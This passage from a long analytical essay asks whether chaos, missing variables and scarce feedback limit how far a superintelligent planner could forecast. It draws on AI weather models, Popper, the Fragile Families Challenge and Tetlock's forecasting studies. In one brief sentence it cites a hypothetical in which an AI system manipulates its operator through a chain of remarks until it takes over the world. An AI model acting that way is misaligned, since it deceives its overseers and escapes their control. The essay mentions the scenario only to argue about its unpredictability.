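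Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the method requires knowing the weather that came afterwards. The changes might also have compensated for flaws in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the altered starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its day-four error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

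Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakened the case further. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the ten-day error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state in the same 36 cases. Since the two adjustments worked about equally well, the improvement can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

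Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting changes to the starting state only when they also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The altered starting state then reduced GraphCast's error by 31% on one standard measure, compared with 79% without this check. Pangu-Weather's gain rose from 14% to 21%. Vonich and Hakim now say that possible overfitting makes them less certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit.

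AI models have another weakness as evidence on this question. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), gave six of them starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a physics-based model, such differences grow rapidly around storms and then spread. None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth, and others showed growth that came from numerical noise, which in some cases depended on processor type. Vonich and Hakim can answer that their forecasts matched real weather, not just another simulation, but that answer depends on their defence against overfitting.

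The lack of a butterfly effect in AI weather models may help explain why their forecasts are so accurate. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace both to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With one-hour steps, small differences grew much more like they do in physics-based models, but the forecasts' useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. They argue that AI models learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without picking up the fast-growing errors. Similarly, a port planner might do better to model yearly trade than to simulate every ship.

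Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now do it with about forty years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today, which neural networks don't do. An argument that no intelligence could forecast something can be wrong because it assumes a particular method. Even so, a forecasting limit of thirty days rather than fourteen would make no difference to a plan for 2062.

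### What stays predictable

The designers of Tuas need to know how high the sea is likely to be and how often severe storms will come, not what the weather will be on a particular afternoon in 2062. Chaos is much less of an obstacle to predicting these long-term conditions. Lorenz suggested that tiny disturbances change the order of weather events but not their frequency.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but describe two exceptions. In some systems, the statistics change unpredictably. Others can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, depending on how they start. A planner who assumed that storms would remain as frequent as in the past could be wrong for either reason.

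Forecasters can also estimate how uncertain they should be. They typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and a wide spread indicates that the atmosphere is in an unpredictable state. The resulting probabilities let relief agencies make good decisions without knowing whether a disaster will happen. Palmer describes how agencies choose a threshold in advance by weighing costs and benefits, and send food and medicine before a disaster if its forecast probability exceeds that threshold.

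Slowly changing parts of a system usually stay predictable for longer than fast ones. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes an AI model that forecasts only the slow parts of the weather, two weeks to two months ahead. The model did about as well overall as the European centre's physics-based system and better on several measures at weeks five and six. In *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025), an AI program corrected three existing systems' forecasts of a weather pattern that moves slowly across the tropics, which extended the forecasts' useful range by two to eight days.

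Physical laws also keep some quantities constant. Heninger's ball never changes speed, because the table has no friction and the disks return all its energy. Nobody could predict its position after a thousand bounces, but the distance it had travelled would still be exactly its initial speed multiplied by the elapsed time.

### Steering a chaotic system

A planner can sometimes control a system that it can't predict. Suppose a pinball player measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce and nudges it back onto the chosen path. By the next bounce the error has grown to half a millimetre, and the player corrects it again. The player can keep the ball on the path for as long as these corrections continue, but after four bounces without one, the error would be six centimetres. Someone who knew the starting position a million times more precisely, but could not touch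 the ball afterwards, would lose track of it after 12 bounces.

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small, well-timed adjustments could hold a chaotic system on a regular path, and physicists have controlled real chaotic systems in roughly this way since the 1990s. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control even the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew.

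In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable", because a very weak influence can eventually have a large effect. A one-nanometre nudge moves the pinball by about a centimetre ten bounces later. But to choose the right nudge, the player has to know to within a nanometre where the ball would otherwise have gone. Another commenter pointed out that opponents who watch the system more closely can cancel the nudge, or make their own decisions at random so that nobody can plan around them.

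Steering depends more on endurance than on foresight, because the planner only has to predict as far as its next correction. A digital mind that never tires would be well suited to it, but so would a port authority with good sensors and staff who work in shifts. Neither could move a port to a better coast after building the terminals.

### Is chaos a bar to superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to question whether a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at practically everything. They define a superintelligence as a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a similar intellect in 1814, one that knew every force and position in nature and for which "nothing would be uncertain".

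One answer to Laplace is that no mind could know the positions exactly. Instruments have finite precision, calculations involve rounding, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add noise. In a chaotic system, any of these errors eventually grows large enough to matter. This limits how well any mind can do at tasks that require detailed prediction, sometimes severely. A superintelligence could do little better than people at predicting pinball because the task is too hard, just as it couldn't beat them at tic-tac-toe because the game is too easy.

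AI Impacts thinks chaos may also limit how well human behaviour can be predicted. If chaos makes some of a person's reactions unpredictable, a superintelligence can't plan by simulating how that person would respond to every possible remark. For example, no mind could reliably predict the chain of events in a story AI Impacts describes, in which an AI system says something to its operator, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and so on until the system takes over the world.

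Chaos might also make it harder to emulate a brain. If neurons amplify tiny disturbances, an accurate copy might have to include individual proteins, or even atoms. One LessWrong commenter doubted that this was an obstacle to building an equally capable mind, because a program could work on the same principles as a brain and use random numbers wherever the brain was chaotic. An emulated port planner would soon have different thoughts from the original, but could still plan ports just as well.

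Critics of the argument accept that chaos limits prediction but deny that it prevents a superintelligence from outwitting people. People face the same limits and have still travelled to the Moon, so chaos does not make planning useless. Anyone arguing that a digital mind would have little advantage would need to show that people have already found nearly all the patterns that remain predictable despite chaos, and science keeps finding more.

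The critics add that an intelligent planner would avoid relying on anything it couldn't predict. Professional pinball players do this by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, so it spends little time among the disks.

Another commenter objected that Heninger and Johnson had conflated whether a superintelligence would know everything with whether it would be far more capable than people. An AI system that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking at 100 times normal speed, would be far ahead of humanity without being omniscient. Heninger and Johnson concede that there are "undoubtedly many tasks" that could be done much better than humans do them, so the two positions are largely compatible.

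The reply refutes the claim that chaos alone rules out a decision-making advantage, but it doesn't establish that there is one. The undiscovered regularities might be mostly in chemistry or mathematics, not in how trade and politics develop over fifty years. Kosoy's example, long-run growth, is a regularity people already know about.

### Whether societies are chaotic

The evidence for chaos is much stronger in physics than in human affairs. The growth of error in Heninger's three disks follows from geometry, while the evidence for chaos in the planets and the atmosphere comes mainly from simulations that start in nearly identical states. Single neurons and small networks can be chaotic in some conditions but not others, and AI Impacts says that researchers can seldom tell chaos from noise in recordings of a whole brain.

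AI Impacts is more tentative about groups of people. Traffic may be chaotic at some rates of flow, although city planners try to prevent this. Markets probably involve some chaos, but they are also unpredictable because traders look for patterns and act on them, which tends to make the patterns disappear.

To test whether a society is chaotic, researchers would have to run it twice from almost the same starting point and measure how fast the two histories separated. They can do this with a simulated society, but then the result depends on the simulation. Records of real societies are short. Fifty years of annual container counts, for example, provide only fifty numbers. An anecdote about a small accident that changed history can't show that small differences generally grow, or how quickly.

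Even if individual people behave chaotically, the totals that matter to a planner may not. Air molecules bounce off one another chaotically, yet the pressure in a tyre barely changes from one minute to the next. Similarly, even if no one can predict what one shipping clerk will decide this morning, that may not make Singapore's yearly port traffic any harder to forecast.

If world trade is chaotic, how much further ahead a digital mind could plan with better data depends on trade's Lyapunov time. A digital mind that knew the starting state a thousand times more precisely than its rivals would see 6.9 Lyapunov times further ahead. That is about seven months if the Lyapunov time is one month, which is little use for choosing a port site, but 69 years if it is ten years. Nobody has a reliable estimate of world trade's Lyapunov time, or knows whether it has one.

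Some surprises have nothing to do with chaos. A port planner might not know about a rival's secret contract, but better information could fix that. New York's officials misjudged their piers because they were planning for the wrong kind of ship, not because a tiny measurement error had grown for twenty years.

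## Changes that no model contains

A planner facing chaos has the right variables but can't measure them precisely enough. New York's officials, by contrast, could have measured the city's cargo, tides and truck queues perfectly and still learned nothing about containers. Suppose a port's traffic depends equally on two unrelated things, the growth of trade and the kind of ship that carries it, but the planner's model includes only trade growth. Even perfect data on trade would leave half the variation in traffic unexplained.

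A model can lack something important because nobody has discovered it yet, because people change their behaviour when they hear the forecast, or because nobody has a basis for putting a probability on it.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the future course of history. He argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.

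*Can we predict the future course of history?* points out that the second step is the key one. Popper defended it by arguing that anyone who could set out today what scientists will discover in 2050 would have discovered it today. Someone in 1750 who could describe germs well enough to forecast what doctors would do about them would already have had the germ theory of disease. Popper applied the argument to machines too. A computer can't predict its own future results, because it would have to work them out first, and then they would no longer be in the future.

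This rules out less than Popper's conclusion suggests. Popper allowed that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under given conditions. A planner can also predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a crude rule for such cases in 1993. Container ships have been in use for 70 years. If today is a random moment in the life of that technology, the chance that it lasts at least another 50 years is 70/(70 + 50), or about 58%. Tuas's planners could therefore allow for a 42% chance that something replaces the container by 2076. The rule doesn't help them design berths for the replacement, and it is simple enough that a digital mind would have no advantage over a human in applying it.

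A digital mind might plan better by making discoveries before its rivals do. Popper's argument implies that it can't predict its own next discovery, but once it has made one, it could still predict that slower researchers will make the same discovery later.

Discoveries also take time to change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been futile to try to predict electricity. But they also write that nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work. A manufacturer who had never imagined electric motors still had decades to respond to them. New York had some warning too, since it rebuilt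 its ill-fated terminal in 1963, seven years after a ship had carried containers out of Newark, just across the harbour. Popper's argument doesn't excuse the city's officials, because the discovery they needed had already been made.

### When people react to the forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a published forecast of port traffic can change what it predicts. Suppose shipping lines avoid ports they expect to be crowded, so the number of ships that arrive next month is 300 minus half the number the port forecasts. Only a forecast of 200 would be correct. If the port forecasts 300 ships, 150 arrive, and if it forecasts 150, 225 arrive.

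Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a self-consistent forecast of this kind exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. But the forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast in order to find it, which may be harder than predicting what they would have done without it.

If reactions are abrupt, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose 250 ships will come unless the port forecasts more than 200, in which case one large shipping alliance sends 100 of them elsewhere. A forecast of 200 or fewer brings 250 ships, and a higher forecast brings 150, so any forecast the port announces will be wrong. The port could keep its forecast secret, but competitors would learn something about it once construction began.

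Other forecasts help cause what they predict. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands. More practice would have made him more confident and killed more patients. Similarly, a port authority that forecasts growth and builds extra berths, which then attract ships, could mistake its own influence for foresight.

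Kahneman and Klein also use share prices as an example. If public information could show that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Similarly, if ten ports bought the same forecasting system and it identified one neglected route, all ten might build for it and most would lose money. Past records would also become a poorer guide as AI systems took over decisions from shipping executives, because the records describe how the executives behaved.

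### When there is no basis for a probability

The economist Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) that some chances cannot be measured. He used "risk" for cases where a probability comes from the symmetry of dice or from records of many similar events, such as house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that "we simply do not know" about such matters, and his examples included the price of copper twenty years ahead and when a new invention would become obsolete.

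One objection is that people who have to act can't avoid probabilities. Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that people's bets reveal how strongly they believe things. A planner who builds a port that will return either twice its cost or nothing is acting as if the chance of success were above 50%. But acting on a number doesn't make it a good estimate. With no record of similar cases to settle the matter, one sensible planner might say 20% and another 70%, and a digital mind could produce a third number with no better grounds for it.

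Sometimes a planner can make the best choice without an accurate probability. In the earlier example, a planner could spend $100 million on a container port now for a possible return of $200 million, or reserve the land for $10 million and, if containers had won after ten years, build the port then for a return of $180 million. If the chance of success is *p*, building now gains 200*p* − 100 on average, in millions of dollars, and reserving the land gains 80*p* − 10. Reserving is the best choice for any *p* between 12.5% and 75%. The planners who say 20% and 70% can therefore agree on what to do, and a more accurate probability would change their decision only if it fell outside that range.

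This approach still requires someone to think of container shipping. A planner can assign a 20% chance to "something not on the list" and check over many decisions whether surprises happen about that often. That 20% chance may be a good reason to keep money in reserve, but it doesn't help the planner decide which land to buy.

### Predicting individual lives

Attempts to predict what will happen to particular people give some idea of how much missing variables and later surprises matter. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams received data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. Researchers had collected 12,942 variables per family between the child's birth and age nine. The teams used these to predict six outcomes at age 15,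 including school grades, eviction and whether the child's main carer had lost a job. They could see the outcomes for half the families, which made the task easier than forecasting the future. The organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they hadn't seen.

The score, R², is the fraction by which a model reduces the mean squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. Perfect predictions score 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about a tenth smaller. A simple model did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than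 to the actual outcomes, so averaging them helped little.

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to investigate. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), divides the prediction error into two parts. Learning error comes from having too few families or too poor a method to work out what the data imply. Irreducible error would remain even if a forecaster knew the true average outcome for every combination of recorded facts.

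The interviews revealed both chance events and variables the survey had missed. Bella (a pseudonym) had a stable childhood, but after the last survey her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and played video games. No survey at age nine could have recorded either event. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was young, which the survey could have asked about but didn't.

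More questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because a model would have more to learn from the same few thousand families. If all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

The six outcomes in the Challenge were not unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure typically did little better than a simple one. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods from established software libraries, so they didn't test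 whether the newest AI systems would do better.

A Dutch competition did include newer methods and far more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The two data sets were a survey of 1,382 people and official records on about six million. The F1 score in the table combines the share of actual births that a model predicted with the share of its predicted births that happened. A perfect model scores 1.

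| Basis for the prediction | Survey | Official records |
|---|---|---|
| A few basic facts, such as age, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| People's stated plans to have children | 0.64 | Not recorded |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated limit from chance in conception and pregnancy | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Asking people about their plans helped more than having official records on millions of people. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises its scores, but the best survey model still scored 0.63 after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this. A language model trained further on the official records scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. Adding records beyond about 100,000 people hardly improved the best model. The best scores were well below the estimated limit, so better questions or methods might improve them.

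These results are less discouraging for a port planner than they look, because a total such as world trade may be easier to predict than the individual decisions behind it. But a port's success may depend on one government, one canal and two or three shipping alliances, which would make predicting it more like predicting Bella's grades. The predictions in these studies also covered only three and six years.

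### A simulated car company

Planners also have to cope with events they didn't predict. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a computer game in which 344 people, students and senior bank executives, each ran a simulated American car company. Each round represented a year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players tried to maximise their company's market value and to last as long as possible before a virtual board dismissed them. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, played the same game, and the study compared it with the two best students and two of the executives.

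GPT-4o did better than the people on almost every measure, including profit and market share, but the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students. The designers had included shocks such as the market collapse during Covid-19, which changed demand, pushed down prices and disrupted supplies. The best students had kept stocks low, avoided rigid contracts and grown cautiously. GPT-4o had some early successes and kept pursuing growth until a shock ended its success. Its training data presumably included a good deal about the pandemic, so it probably failed more from a lack of caution than from a lack of knowledge.

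The executives made the same mistake, and the board dismissed them sooner than it dismissed the students. This makes the experiment poor evidence that people handle surprises better than AI systems. The two students were also the best of a large group, so they may have been lucky as well as cautious, while GPT-4o was not chosen from hundreds of players in this way. Four people and one model from 2024 are a small basis for any conclusion. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) also notes that a company founded by one of the researchers developed the game.

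INSEAD's *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones* describes a different experiment, which gave the same business case to human boards and to a simulated board of AI agents. Evaluators rated the AI board much higher on the quality of its decisions and its use of evidence. But they were judging a discussion, and a board can argue well for a strategy that will fail when the next shock comes.

### Too few chances to learn

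A person with a 60-year career can make and check two 25-year forecasts, one after the other, while a mind that lasts a thousand years can make and check forty. Thinking faster doesn't increase either number, because each forecast still takes 25 years to check.

Two forecasts are too few to tell skill from luck, because someone guessing at random on yes-or-no questions has a 25% chance of getting both right. With forty questions, a forecaster who is right 70% of the time would get 28 right on average, and a guesser would have only about a 1% chance of doing at least that well. But a digital mind that began forecasting in 2026 would have to wait until 2051 to check its first 25-year forecast, just as a person would. If it made these forecasts one after another, checking forty would take a thousand years, and by then the first might be of little help in understanding the world.

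A forecaster can get more feedback by making a new 25-year forecast every year. Someone with a 60-year career could then check about 35 of them, but forecasts made in consecutive years share 24 of their 25 years. Forecasting a hundred ports at once has a similar drawback, because one war or invention can affect them all, and using more copies of a digital mind to watch them doesn't change that.

Kahneman studied the errors in people's intuition and Klein studied its successes, but they agreed that experience builds intuitive skill only under two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues, and people must have enough practice and feedback to learn them. Fire commanders often have both, because burning buildings tend to show signs before they collapse and commanders soon find out whether a warning was right. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback but few reliable cues.

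Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting failed because the environment was too unpredictable. They based this on Tetlock's finding that experts forecast no better than newspaper readers. They also argued that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but nobody can say how.

The experts may instead have failed because people who forecast distant events get very little feedback, so they might not learn reliable cues even if these existed. If the cues exist but people die before they can learn them, a longer-lived digital mind could eventually become the first real expert in fifty-year plans, though even a thousand years of practice won't help it if there are no cues to learn.

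### Learning from other people's history

A planner can learn from outcomes it didn't live through. The years from 1800 to 2025 contain nine 25-year periods, and historians have records of many ports, industries and governments in each. A digital mind could take what planners knew in 1900, forecast 1925, compare the forecast with what happened, and repeat this for thousands of cases. Faster thinking helps here because the outcomes are already available.

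People can pass on expertise in a similar way. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a newborn intensive-care unit who could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases, found cues that were missing from the medical literature, and turned these into a course so that new nurses could learn the signs without years of experience. Fire commanders also seem to learn from imagined fires. A digital mind could rehearse far more futures than a commander could, but they would be the wrong ones if its simulator left out containers.

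Broad knowledge may also reduce the amount of data a forecaster needs. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model, already trained on general text, that learned to predict events in people's lives from the records of about 65,000 individuals. An earlier system, life2vec, started from scratch and used records of about fifteen times as many people. The newer model beat traditional models across a set of 18 tasks. The language model in the Dutch competition had no such success, so general knowledge doesn't always make up for missing facts about the people concerned.

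Some improvement is possible without new feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. People often judge the same case differently on different occasions, whereas a formula doesn't. A digital mind that applied its own rules consistently would have the same advantage, but a port authority could also get it by using a spreadsheet.

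The historical record has gaps that more reading can't fill. A digital mind that already knows how the twentieth century went may also find it hard to forecast 1925 from 1900 without using hindsight. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, and that learning more about society often requires experiments on people or institutions. Because such experiments can do harm, societies limit how fast anyone can run them. Thought alone could not have shown in 2012 how shipping lines would use a fully automated port the size of Tuas. Singapore is finding out as it opens each phase, and rival ports can observe the results.

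## How accurate long-range human forecasts have been

Decades-old predictions whose dates have passed show how well people could forecast the distant future, and so how accurate a digital mind would have to be to do better. But researchers have been able to score very few of them.

### Why the record is thin

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts, so Luke Muehlhauser searched for past forecasts of ten years or more. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, his 2019 review, concludes that it is difficult to learn much from those past forecasts.

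Many long-range forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. Forecasters in 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

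Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers who tried to verify this had to decide what counts as a city, and their sources had figures for other years but not for 2000.

Few forecasters gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who was 50% confident in each and a bad one for someone who was 90% confident. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people can read them differently. In 1961 the American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

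Without a complete record of past predictions, believers in long-range forecasting cite the ones that look prescient, and sceptics cite the failures. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast mentions a classic example of apparent prescience, John Maynard Keynes's warning in 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles would bring great risks to Europe. Keynes was right about the danger, but he could hardly have foreseen the particular events that led to war twenty years later.

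Muehlhauser commissioned a study to improve the record. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 old forecasts, but treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. This produced some strange verdicts:

- A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years, because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.
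- A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in work in 1990 at 55.2%. The true figure was 58.5%, but Mullins marked the forecast wrong because the share had reached 55% too early, in 1985.
- A forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 has no date to get wrong, yet it went into the same analysis.

Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results. The same caution applies to an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, on which Mullins modelled the new one. Kott and Perconti report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) that Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38% to 39% for technology forecasts up to ten years ahead, but only 14% for longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a 20-year forecast could be six years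 out. The longer forecasts did worse despite having this extra room for error. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers because they were so rare.

### Expert Political Judgment

Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself. He collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, on questions such as whether inflation would rise or which party would win an election. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

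Gardner and Tetlock (2011) recall in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were the most accurate. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that things they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

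The experts who forecast better differed from the rest in how they thought. Those whom Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything, often declared outcomes certain or impossible, and did worse than guessing. Those he called foxes drew on many sources, changed direction in mid-argument and readily said "maybe". They beat guessing and sometimes the rule of predicting more of the same, though not by much.

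Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people have cited this as a limit on foresight. The scores Muehlhauser took from Tetlock's book show a gentler decline. Experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer forecasts, mostly for three to five years ahead, captured about 13%. For people forecasting outside their own field, the figures were about 14% and 13%. The experts were therefore not much more accurate than well-informed outsiders, and even their forecasts for the next two years were weak. The book doesn't show how accurate forecasts are over decades, because none of its 25-year forecasts had come due.

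### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored a small set of long-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last of them came due in 2022. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

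Fifteen of the 47 people had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group had written about secession or border disputes. The rest were well educated but not specialists in the relevant subject. Everyone spent roughly a minute on each country.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the three countries accounted for five events in 42 questions, or 12%. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases, or 23%, including Sudan and Ukraine.

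The table shows the Brier scores, where lower is better. The first two rows are for simple rules. The first rule always predicts no change, and the second gives every candidate the same probability, equal to how often the event turned out to happen. The second rule is hard to beat because it uses a frequency nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecaster | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
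|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| True frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of a forecast based on the true frequency of events. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and both groups' error was only about 12% lower than that of a forecast based on the true frequency. As forecasts looked further ahead, error grew about two and a half times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons.

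In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the same forecasts by AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. If one event of each kind is picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the forecaster gave the higher probability to the one that happened, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

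Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 80% and 40% to two ports that later double their traffic, and 50%, 20% and 10% to three that don't. There are six ways to pair a port that doubled with one that didn't, and the forecaster ranks five of the pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all five probabilities would leave it unchanged, because the AUC depends only on the ranking. (The curve in the name plots the share of events a decision-maker would catch against the share of false alarms, for every threshold at which they might act. Acting whenever the nuclear specialists' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the events, with false alarms on 4% of the rest.)

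| Forecasts | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Accuracy fell fastest on topics where expertise did not improve forecasts. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead grew as forecasts extended further into the future, whereas Barak and Edelman expect a better forecaster's lead to shrink. The specialists' lead may still shrink eventually, but it had not done so after 25 years.

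The specialists' knowledge was simple. On average they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a chance of just over 70% of having nuclear weapons within 25 years, while the generalists gave them just over 50%. One specialist explained in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but strong forces deterred most of them, and that sanctions were too weak to overcome nationalism in South Asia and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues think the answers to a few questions might reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, aid or air strikes could stop it. A digital mind could ask these questions without superhuman calculation, though somebody has to work out which ones to ask.

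Some of the error came from faulty arithmetic. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their longer-range forecasts by less than this calculation implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the implied increase. Averaging several people's forecasts also reduced error, most of all at 25 years. A digital mind could easily do both the arithmetic and the averaging, but so could a human organization with a dozen advisers.

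### How easy the questions were

Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, and they kept only subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. When change is this rare, a low Brier score is easy to get. Someone who ruled out every nuclear candidate would have scored 0.12 over 25 years, less than half the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

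Some candidates, such as Sweden and Brazil, were also easy to dismiss. This raises the AUC, since a forecaster gets credit for ranking Pakistan above Sweden. A crude rule could assign the same high probability to every country that Tetlock and colleagues list as having an ongoing weapons programme (North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya) or as having already exploded a device (India and Israel), and the same low probability to all the others. Over 25 years, this rule's AUC is about 0.91, slightly better than the generalists' 0.89. A careful newspaper reader could therefore have scored fairly close to the specialists' 0.97.

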